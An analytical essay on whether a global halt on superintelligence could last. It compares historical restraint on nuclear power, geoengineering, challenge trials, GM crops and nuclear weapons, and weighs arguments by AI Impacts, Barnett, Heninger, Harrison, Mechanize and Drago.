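Grace also pointed out that slowing AI need not begin with a global treaty. Funders could support safer research instead, scientists could refuse certain projects, and journals could certify a result without publishing the details. The physicist Leo Szilárd and several colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Grace's best example of restraint without a treaty is the genetic modification of humans. It could make a country more competitive, but hardly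 any country pursues it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

### Three temptations that people resisted

Grace had only guessed at how much the restrained technologies were worth. Her colleagues at AI Impacts began to estimate this in the Resisted Technological Temptations Project. They look for cases in which someone gave up a large gain because of concerns about others. For AI Impacts, these concerns include ethical objections, risks to people who could not defend themselves, and risks that the decision-maker did not believe in.

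A developer who agreed with MIRI could stop out of self-interest, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill its developers. But a developer who thought MIRI was wrong would be giving up a large gain because other people were afraid, which is the situation the project studied.

Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases in detail. AI Impacts gives these rough estimates of what people gave up:

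| Case | Estimated loss | Start of the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974, when scientists first proposed it |
| Trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 |

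The range for nuclear power is a little lower than Heninger's separate estimate of $16 billion a year for the United States alone. The researchers chose these cases because they looked like examples of restraint, so the cases cannot show how common restraint is.

#### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's environment to counteract global warming. Heninger studied the most widely discussed method, in which aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which one large country could afford. Spraying could shift rainfall, damage the ozone layer and reduce solar power, but Heninger judged these risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming.

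The trillions of dollars in the table overstate the temptation to try geoengineering, because the whole world would share them. A large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with dikes for the same money or less, and an oil company that tried geoengineering might lose access to important markets.

Scientists themselves held back geoengineering research at first. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers a year, because most considered the subject forbidden. Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

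Opponents had more success against outdoor experiments. A British project called SPICE announced a test in September 2011, postponed it that month and cancelled it in April 2012. Campaigners had objected, but the lead scientist attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a related balloon. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test its equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold.

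Campaigners and scientists deliberately restrained geoengineering research, but governments have not yet had to give up much. Most of the damage from warming lies in the future, and the particles would take effect within months or years, so a country can wait and still use them later. The lack of research is harder to explain than the lack of use. Opponents argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and then block the small experiments that could help show whether it is.

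#### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers, give the others a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose, which takes fewer people and less time. American ethics committees, which Congress established in 1974, seldom approve challenge trials. Researchers around the world carried out at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. No one tested a COVID-19 vaccine this way until regulators had already approved several.

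Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a study of the harm this caution caused. The study estimated that challenge trials early in the pandemic would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life, which works out to 720,000 years for each month gained. Manufacturers would also have needed enough doses ready to make use of the extra time.

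The committees were deliberately protecting volunteers and did not decide to go without vaccines, which drug companies still developed and sold. The companies may have lost little by waiting. The case is therefore good evidence that ethical rules can delay something very valuable in an emergency, but weaker evidence that companies will give up a profitable product.

### Norms, accidents and cautious regulators

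Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), while warning that the writing overstated Korzekwa's confidence. The main lesson was that rules restrain companies much more strongly when the public would regard breaking them as disgraceful. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. An executive who proposed building a reactor without following the safety rules would face similar contempt.

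Accidents seem to strengthen these norms. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa could not tell how much such events had changed people's minds and how much they had just given existing opponents a memorable story. Merkel's quick reversal on nuclear power after Fukushima suggests that accidents can change policy directly, at least where opposition is already strong.

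Korzekwa also thought that regulators have lopsided incentives. They take the blame if they approve something that causes harm, but they get little credit if it goes well and little blame for the benefits lost when they refuse. A committee that approves a fatal trial will face an inquiry, while one that delays a vaccine by a month probably won't. This helps to explain how restrictions survive when they cost society billions. But many Americans did come to blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for delay, and in 2025 the president ordered it to decide faster.

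Korzekwa's summary overstates the effect of safety oversight on nuclear construction costs in the United States. It attributes a tenfold rise to oversight, which was only one of several causes.

Korzekwa expected norms to matter for AI as well, but saw several difficulties. Scientists kept geoengineering taboo when hardly anyone worked on it, whereas thousands of people already have careers in AI. Inspectors can easily recognise a reactor under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine.

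The most serious difficulty with the comparison is that partial success may not be enough for AI. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing half the plants prevents about half the harm. But a single superintelligence might endanger everyone, in which case restrictions that worked only as well as those on nuclear power, which left hundreds of reactors running, would be inadequate.

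### Whether a long halt would need a police state

Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher of the same surname) thought that governments might well restrain AI for a long time and that this would probably be a mistake. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Barnett defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

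Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could pass an explicit ban, as many have for human cloning. They could tighten safety rules until development became impractical, as Barnett thought the United States had done with nuclear power. Or they could declare a short pause and keep extending it, as Germany did after Fukushima.

Barnett thought a pause meant to be short would tend to last because no one knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could let developers suddenly train much more powerful models, and that prospect would make governments reluctant to lift it.

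Germany is a weaker example than Barnett suggests, because its three-month shutdown mostly returned the country to the nuclear phase-out it had passed in 2002 and postponed only months before Fukushima. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, including the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, which Barnett cites.

Barnett doubted that an AI pause could last indefinitely without drastic enforcement. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens because a country can profit by offering lower taxes than its neighbours. A country that broke an AI agreement might gain far more. Barnett thought it could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

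Falling costs would make cheating easier. Barnett used an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to suggest that developers might eventually train a human-level AI with 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase within seven to ten years.

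Better methods could reduce the cost even faster. In computer vision, researchers had estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If AI in general improved at that rate and chip prices halved every two and a half years, a $1 million training run would cost about $6 after ten years. Many individuals could then afford one, and inspectors could no longer rely on finding large data centres to detect it.

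Barnett concluded that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state to last more than a few decades, though this depended on how well countries could cooperate. One reader objected that governments would almost certainly end the pause before they accepted such a state. That is a reasonable reply to the fear of tyranny, but it gives supporters of an indefinite pause little reason to expect it to last.

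#### Heninger's answer from nuclear power

Heninger answered Barnett and others in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Heninger wrote that someone in 1978 who learned that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. Instead, regulators gradually made reactors too expensive, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

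Heninger thought regulation could stop AI in the same undramatic way. Most proposals target advanced chips, and at several stages of making them, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. American prosecutors can also reach people abroad. They tried Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded a cryptocurrency exchange and moved it to the Bahamas. If governments restricted AI for a long time, investors and researchers would leave for other industries, so methods would improve much more slowly than in 2023.

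The disagreement depends most on the fall in costs. The $6 figure assumes that research continues at full speed during a pause, which is unlikely if companies cannot use the results to build better models. But even much slower progress would eventually put dangerous training runs within reach of small groups. Reactors never posed this problem, because they became more expensive and no one could secretly build one from ordinary electronics.

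Heninger admitted that most of the evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, which helps somewhat in judging whether a pause could last 100 years but very little in judging whether one could last 1,000. The two sides nearly agree about 50 years, because Barnett also thought steadily tightening rules might hold AI back that long. For anything longer, Heninger argued that a police state would be no more reliable than ordinary rules, because either would last only if each generation persuaded the next that it was worth keeping.

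Events since 2023 suggest that 50 years may be a long time for a restriction to go unchallenged. In 2025, Trump issued orders within two weeks of each other to loosen the rules on supersonic flight and nuclear reactors. The American ban on supersonic flight over land was then 52 years old, and reactor building had been stalled for more than forty years. As of December 2026, the ban was still in force and the orders had not yet led to a large reactor. But a halt to superintelligence might have to survive many presidents who try to loosen it, in several countries at once.

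Copying a technology is also much easier than inventing it, as Heninger conceded. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by Heninger's count only the United States and France developed them independently. A halt would therefore be most likely to work if it began before anyone built a superintelligence. Even then, developers already share many of the methods that lead towards one, and a finished model is far easier to copy than a reactor.

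Heninger also relied on the point that innovation seldom moves abroad when regulation destroys its main centre. This point is weaker for AI, which has strong centres in both the United States and China.

In 2023, Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but has since become much more favourable to AI development. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett described becoming more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation, and explained the ideas behind the change. Barnett then co-wrote a 2025 essay defending technological determinism. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett argued for speeding AI up, mainly because it could bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today.

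### Suleyman's doubt and the study of protest

In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, instead compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing, which spread through the whole economy and lead to many other inventions. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, Japan shut out most foreign influence for almost 300 years, and China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually gave in. Suleyman concluded that such technologies spread by default and that not building AI was no longer an option.

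Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied that delay can be valuable even if a technology eventually spreads. This is a good answer to Suleyman if AI researchers can use the time to make superintelligence safe. But the Ottoman and Japanese restrictions lasted so long partly because they did not have to stop printers in Venice or gunsmiths in London, who carried on working. A halt on superintelligence would have to stop AI developers in other countries too.

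Harrison also objected to the comparison with electricity and printing. Individual inventors developed most of the older general-purpose technologies, while a few very large companies build the leading AI models amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison therefore looked for technologies with similar commercial or political forces behind them. A few companies are easier to regulate than scattered inventors but can lobby much harder, so it is unclear whether this difference makes AI easier or harder to halt.

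Harrison then estimated how much protests had raised the probability of restraint in several cases. The estimates were 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's nuclear phase-out, 30 to 50 points for Europe's moratorium on new GM crops, and 30 to 60 points for the Harvard geoengineering experiment.

These numbers are personal judgments, not the output of a statistical model. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests, spent only two to four hours researching most cases, and asked experts to point out mistakes. The haste shows in errors such as listing Italy among countries that never introduced nuclear power, although it ran four plants before closing them.

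Harrison originally calculated each figure as 100% minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without protests. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this exaggerates the protests' influence. Suppose an outcome had a 70% chance without protests and an 80% chance with them. The original method would put the protests' influence at 30 percentage points, but they added only 10. Harrison accepted the criticism and revised the definition.

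The German estimate is also hard to interpret because it depends on which protests one supposes never happened. Large demonstrations followed Fukushima in 2011, but the movement that led to the 2002 phase-out law began in the 1970s. Merkel might still have closed the reactors without the 2011 marches, but the law she returned to would probably not have existed without the longer movement. Harrison's range seems reasonable for the marches but too low for the whole movement.

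Harrison studied the crop moratorium much more thoroughly, spending 70 to 80 hours on the research and surveying six historians. *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* reports that opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Activists were stepping up their campaigns in those years, but newspapers were also covering mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and no one can say precisely how much of the rise each caused.

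Protesters had a more direct effect on field trials. They destroyed so many experimental crops that one British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The moratorium must also have discouraged companies, since they had little reason to test crops they could not sell.

Harrison thought AI protesters could learn from the campaign against GM crops, which emphasized injustice and built a broad alliance of farmers, religious groups, consumers and environmentalists. But Harrison expected a pause to be hard to win in the short term, mainly because protesters lacked allies in government. Opponents of GM crops had sympathetic Greens in several governing coalitions, and a few countries could block approvals for all of Europe. No governing party supported an AI pause in 2023, and Harrison doubted that individual American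 states could stop developers, who could move elsewhere.

Campaigners have used the historical record more confidently. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, PauseAI, a group that organises protests against advanced AI, cites the treaty that ended production of the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, along with several arms agreements. It also cites human cloning, which about 60 countries have fully or partly banned without a binding treaty, and which no one is known to have carried out. PauseAI argues that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough to pause the most advanced models because China is far behind. But MIRI's researchers, who also want a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

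## The objection that restrained technologies had substitutes

People who doubt that governments can stop AI often accept that some countries gave up reactors or GM crops, but reply that those countries had other ways to get electricity and food. The fullest version of this reply is in *The future of AI is already written* by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company that aims to automate all valuable work. They defend technological determinism by comparing humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers only delay the water.

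They know that the decline of nuclear power in the United States looks like evidence against them. Their answer runs as follows:

1. Governments can easily restrain a technology if people have a substitute that works about as well and costs little more.
2. Nuclear power had such substitutes, including coal, oil, gas and hydropower, so the restrictions on it do not show that people control technology in general.
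3. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else provides, attempts to prevent its development will fail.
4. AI that could do every human job would offer such advantages.
5. Attempts to prevent that kind of AI will therefore fail, though they may delay it.

Barnett and colleagues wrote about AI that replaces human workers, which need not be superintelligent. But a superintelligence could also do nearly any job, and MIRI's proposed halt would block both kinds of AI, so their argument applies to the halt too.

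They also argue from the history of invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available, by Barnett and colleagues' estimate. These examples show that inventors move quickly when nothing stops them. But nobody had forbidden telephones or aluminium smelting, so the examples don't help much in judging whether a ban would hold.

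Mechanize had an interest in persuading people of all this. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". In August 2026 Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google completed the deal, and Besiroglu joined its AI division, Google DeepMind, that month, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

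Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, replied that people who truly thought an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten automation even if they cannot prevent it. Drago has a financial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. These interests are a good reason to check both arguments closely, but they do not refute either. Barnett had already argued in 2023, before founding his company, that an indefinite pause would be very hard to enforce.

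### How good the substitutes were

Of the three civilian cases, Barnett and colleagues discuss only nuclear power, but their claim about substitutes also fits the other two fairly well.

| Restrained technology | What people used instead | How the substitute compared |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Coal and gas | Coal power cost about $20 more per megawatt-hour than power from a cheaply built reactor, and gas power about the same. For each unit of electricity, coal killed about 800 times as many people and gas about 100 times as many |
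| GM crops in European fields | Conventional crops, and imported soy for animal feed | Farmers earned €443 million to €929 million a year less, at most 0.27% of the value of farm output |
| Supersonic airliners over land | Subsonic jets | New York to Los Angeles takes almost two and a half hours longer than it would at Mach 2, but Concorde burned about four times as much fuel per passenger |

Subsonic jets were such a good substitute that most airlines refused Concorde even for the Atlantic, where it could legally fly at full speed.

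Europe's treatment of GM crops supports Barnett and colleagues' argument even more clearly. Europe refused GM crops where conventional ones would do, and most maize farmers lost little by planting ordinary seed. But it let livestock farmers, who had no good replacement for imported GM soy, keep buying it.

In the nuclear case, the substitute was much worse for society than for the companies that chose it, because the people who breathed the smoke bore most of the harm. It is hard to say that the substitute worked "about as well". Societies can evidently give up something very valuable, as long as the substitute satisfies the people with the power to decide.

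Restraint also weakened in several countries when the substitute became worse. Japan restarted reactors after imported fuel raised its electricity prices, and Belgium kept two reactors open after Russia cut off gas. Germany still closed its last three, a few months later than planned. Several African governments banned GM crops even though their farmers had more to gain from them, but growing the crops also put exports at risk, a cost that seed prices did not include.

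A good substitute makes restraint easier but does not explain why a country chooses restraint. France could buy coal and gas on the same world markets as Italy, yet it built 58 reactors while Italy closed its four. American farmers adopted genetically modified soybeans even though they could have kept planting ordinary ones. Where a substitute exists, similar countries can make opposite political choices and keep to them for decades, so they have much more choice than the objection suggests.

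### Whether technologies without substitutes spread anyway

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test than nuclear power, because no conventional weapon is nearly as destructive. They write that many countries built and stockpiled these weapons despite international efforts to stop them.

Far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than people once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries could have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today, as Aaron Thierry (2026) pointed out in a social media thread against the idea that AI is inevitable. Four countries had the bomb when Kennedy spoke, so his warning implied that 11 to 21 more might get it within about 17 years. In the 63 years since, only five more have built lasting arsenals: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. The world's combined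 arsenals have also shrunk by more than 80% since the mid-1980s.

Kennedy's figure is an imperfect baseline, because he was trying to win support for arms control and some of those countries might never have built a bomb. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American nuclear weapons as a substitute for their own. Even so, treaties, export controls and pressure from the great powers probably kept the number of nuclear-armed countries well below what it would have been.

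Whether control of nuclear weapons failed depends on what governments were trying to do. The first bomb is not evidence about prevention, because the United States was building it as fast as it could. The American attempt to keep the technology secret had failed by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The later attempt to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries has mostly worked, and there are nine today. Barnett and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat the whole history as a failure. But the part that succeeded gives only modest support to the case for an AI halt, because limiting superintelligence to nine countries would be useless if one superintelligence could kill everyone.

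The other examples also involve several kinds of control. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchs licensed printers and censored books but did not prevent the growth of Protestantism. These monarchs wanted to control what printers published and had no wish to abolish the press, which also produced Catholic books. Even their censorship partly worked, since Protestantism made little headway in Spain. The Ottoman Empire's long refusal to allow the press came closer to a ban, but it applied only within that empire.

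Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century failed. Smugglers took the designs abroad, and factories spread through Europe and the United States. But Britain was trying to keep to itself a technology that it used every day and that thousands of its workers understood. A country that tried to keep its best AI from rivals would face the same problem. An agreement that nobody will build something is different, because there is no working machine to copy. Even a monopoly can sometimes last. China kept silk-making from reaching the West until about the sixth century, although foreign merchants would have paid dearly for the secret.

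Encryption is the example that should most worry supporters of a halt. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition, pursued developers who spread it, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials read encrypted messages. As Barnett and colleagues point out, the effort collapsed within five years because the software spread over the internet. A trained AI model is also software and just as easy to copy. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, whereas a programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer. Governments would therefore have a much better chance of controlling the training of a model than stopping its spread afterwards.

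Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They reply that clones would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that people have been able to attempt cloning for only about one generation. This is a reasonable defence of their theory, since a government that cloned its best scientists would wait at least twenty years for any benefit, and couples who want children can usually have them in other ways. But holding back superintelligence for one generation would be very useful. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep thirty years ago, and a delay that long would give researchers much of the time that MIRI thinks they may need to make superintelligence safe.

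Thierry gives a military example that Barnett and colleagues do not discuss. In the 1990s China was marketing a laser weapon designed to blind soldiers, yet in 1995 it agreed with the other major powers to ban such weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can give up a weapon that works. But they lost little by doing so, because armies had many other ways to disable an enemy, so the ban also fits the theory that restraint depends on substitutes.

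None of these governments tried to stop everyone from building a technology that did not yet exist and whose benefits would be quick, large and irreplaceable. Barnett and colleagues therefore have little direct evidence that such an attempt must fail, and advocates of a halt have equally little that it could succeed.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues' theory is unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology developed despite opposition offered a decisive advantage and that any technology left undeveloped did not. Drago also points out that they begin their essay by asserting that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses, but by the end they defend this only for technologies with overwhelming advantages.

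The criticism is fair, but Barnett and colleagues could repair the theory. They would need a measure of advantage that researchers could apply before knowing the outcome. One candidate is the yearly gain a country or company could expect over its best alternative, as a share of its income. The measure would also have to include how soon the gain would arrive. Researchers could take these estimates from documents written before any restriction and choose in advance the level above which they expect restraint to fail. They could then test the prediction against a broad list of feared technologies, including many that people built anyway.

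Old forecasts would be an unreliable way to judge how important a technology was. A researcher who trusted the Atomic Energy Commission's inflated 1973 forecast would have ranked nuclear power among the most important technologies of the century, yet Barnett and colleagues now use it as their example of something easy to replace. The commission was promoting reactors, so its estimates should have been discounted, as AI companies' predictions about their own products should be now.

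A month after Drago's reply, the Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about their opponents in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They objected that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book led readers to expect a book full of evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the book did not deliver this. Both sides are predicting the result of something that has never happened, so they could help readers most by committing to predictions about the next few years.

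Drago also disputes the evidence that separate civilisations develop the same things. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts. The example shows that a society can know of a useful device for centuries without using it. But nobody is known to have decided against carts because they were dangerous, so the example is weak evidence that people can restrain a technology on purpose.

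### Single decisions and the speed of change

Another reply to Barnett and colleagues is that one person's decision can change history. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, saw a warning that five American missiles were approaching, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine. If either had decided differently, a nuclear war might have altered the development of technology for centuries.

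This is a good argument against the idea that the future is already fixed, but it gives only limited support to a halt. Petrov and Arkhipov each had to make one good decision, whereas a halt would require officials and developers in many countries to keep making good decisions for decades, and a single government that cheated could undo their work.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, makes a more modest case. It accepts that technology largely shapes society, but extends the image of the stream by noting that some water stays frozen in glaciers for a very long time before it reaches the sea. Most countries have abandoned powerful kings, for example, yet Thais can still go to prison for insulting theirs. The reply also argues that how a society reaches an outcome matters. Canada and India both became independent of Britain, but Canada did so slowly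 and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India was partitioned. By speeding AI up, it argues, Mechanize leaves people less time to prepare.

Barnett and colleagues agree that people can hasten or delay a technology, so the point about speed is hard for them to dismiss. They answer that delay is harmful, since full automation could bring medical cures that would greatly extend billions of lives. But that is an argument about whether a halt would do more harm than good, and someone can accept it without believing that a halt is impossible.

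By late 2026 Erdil, who had also moved to Google DeepMind, was discussing a pause partly as a question of timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had invested in Mechanize. One section heading describes Erdil as thinking it "too early to pause", which is a milder objection than claiming that every pause must fail.

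Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI research, which produces still better systems. According to Patel, the two agreed that society needs a plan, and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. This position differs considerably from the 2025 essay, in which Erdil and the other founders left almost no room for deliberate control.

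In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) treats restraint as one of three abilities that safe development depends on, along with making more capable AI safe and judging how dangerous it is. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. If restraint is an ability, people may get better at it, and the failure of British export laws two centuries ago is weak evidence of how well governments could monitor data centres now.

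### Creating a substitute on purpose

Drago argues that even if restraint does depend on substitutes, people can create them. For a long time, solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels. Governments and investors supported them anyway because of climate change, and as companies built more, costs fell until they could compete. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones.

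Renewable energy is good evidence that new substitutes can be developed, but also that they can take a long time to replace existing technologies. Governments subsidised solar power for decades, and the world still burns enormous amounts of coal and gas. Partial progress still helps the climate, but a substitute for superintelligence might work only if every developer chose it.

The treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a better model. Only a few large companies made these chemicals, and they earned a small part of their revenue from them. Once the companies had developed replacements, they had a reason to support a ban, since it would force their customers to switch. There are also only a few leading AI companies, but AI is most or all of the business for some of them. They would support a ban on superintelligence much more readily if they could make nearly as much money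 from something safer.

Drago thinks the AI industry shows that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who did not expect a return, and Google published the design behind modern language models when it might have profited more by keeping it secret. These choices probably made powerful AI arrive sooner, but they are better evidence that enthusiasts can speed up a technology than that anyone can hold one back.

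### Narrower AI instead of superintelligence

The most obvious substitute for superintelligence is less powerful or more specialised AI. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares support exemptions for medical AI, provided that it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". People could use more of other kinds of AI during a halt if inspectors could reliably tell that nobody was using the same chips to develop more capable systems. For people who worry about losing progress, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest speeding it up in other fields, for example by building more nuclear plants and allowing more biological experiments that might make people healthier.

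Drago proposes a similar substitute, which is to build tools as powerful as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for many other problems. Other parts of Drago's plan would conflict with MIRI's. Drago hopes to give every person a capable model of their own and to let small groups train and run AI on their own equipment. MIRI's draft treaty would gather all large groups of chips into monitored facilities, which would be much harder if powerful AI were spread among millions of people.

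Barnett and colleagues deny that AI tools could compete with full automation for long. In their example, a vacuum cleaner helps a worker clean a room faster, but each room still needs a worker. A company with a thousand cleaning robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. They expect full automation to have the same advantage in nearly every job, so companies that use AI only to help their workers would lose to companies that use it to replace workers.

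The example shows why machines that work alone may beat machines that assist people, but it does not show that those machines must be superintelligent. A cleaning robot does not need to design drugs or plan a war. Self-driving cars replace drivers completely, and Yudkowsky and Soares would allow them. Companies could in principle automate a large part of the economy with many specialised systems, each unable to do much outside its own job. Barnett and colleagues argue against AI that only assists workers, so their argument mostly does not address this possibility.

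Developing a separate narrow tool for every job would be slow and expensive, and some jobs, such as managing a company or doing original research, require a wide range of abilities. Demand has also moved towards more independent systems. In October 2025 Drago wrote that tools for assisting people were already useful, while agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were still disappointing. By August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that businesses had widely adopted coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google was willing to spend heavily to catch up. A government that wanted companies to stay with narrow tools would have to resist a market already moving towards agents.

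Yudkowsky and Soares argue, much as Grace did, that a superintelligence that kills everyone has no benefits to replace. Anyone who believed this would not need a close substitute, but developers who do not believe it will compare narrower AI with the superintelligence they hope to build.

How well narrower AI substitutes for superintelligence depends on who is choosing. A patient gains as much from a drug designed by a specialised system as from the same drug designed by a superintelligence. But a government that fears a rival's superintelligence has no such substitute, because better medical software would not protect it. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind the others, which is a strong argument against one nation stopping on its own.

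The objection is weaker against a halt that binds everyone. If no country has superintelligence, none needs it to keep up with the rest, and narrower AI becomes a much better substitute for governments that mainly fear being overtaken. Inspections would have to convince each government that its rivals had stopped. Even then, everyone would lose the benefits that only a safe superintelligence could have provided, including any cures that narrower systems failed to find.

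## How much larger the incentive to build superintelligence would be

The restrictions on reactors, crops and supersonic airliners each cost less than 1% of the economy concerned. If the growth models with the highest forecasts are right, superintelligence could multiply the size of the whole economy, and a halt would have to hold against a far stronger incentive than in any of those three cases. But economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. Companies and governments also respond to what they expect to gain for themselves, which may differ greatly from the total gain.

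### The three cases and AI in dollars

| Restricted technology | Value forgone each year | Share of the economy concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over the United States | No published estimate, perhaps $2.5 billion | 0.01% |
| Nuclear power in the United States, if it replaced coal | About $250 billion | 0.8% |
| Nuclear power in the United States, if it replaced gas | About $40 billion | 0.1% |
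| Nuclear power in Germany | €3 billion to €8 billion | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| GM crops in European fields | €0.4 billion to €0.9 billion of farm income | Less than 0.01% |

The supersonic figure is a generous guess, based on ten million passengers a year each saving two and a half hours, worth $100 an hour, and it leaves out the extra fuel. The American nuclear figures combine AI Impacts' estimates of direct savings, climate damage and early deaths, with each death valued at $10 million. Even the largest sum in the table equals only about five months of normal growth in the American economy.

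Companies are already spending more than that on AI. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts this year's investment in data centres and AI by the largest American technology companies at more than $800 billion. That is fifty times the $16 billion a year that Americans might have saved directly by replacing coal power with cheap nuclear power. But in 2023, when annual funding for AI was around $100 billion, Korzekwa pointed out for AI Impacts that the value at stake in the historical cases was large by comparison.

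Revenue is much smaller than investment. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported that the company's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported an annual rate of $14 billion in February 2026. Together those sums are about 4% of this year's investment. Both have probably grown a good deal since, and cloud companies also earn money by renting out computing power, so the true gap is narrower. Even so, investors are mostly betting on what AI will be able to do later.

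Published models of that future differ. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, reviews the case for very fast growth. Today a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If AI could do those people's jobs, companies could buy more workers as well as more machines. The extra output would pay for further investment, and some of the new workers would do research that made all the others more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that this could plausibly raise growth to 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, but that nobody should be highly confident it would.

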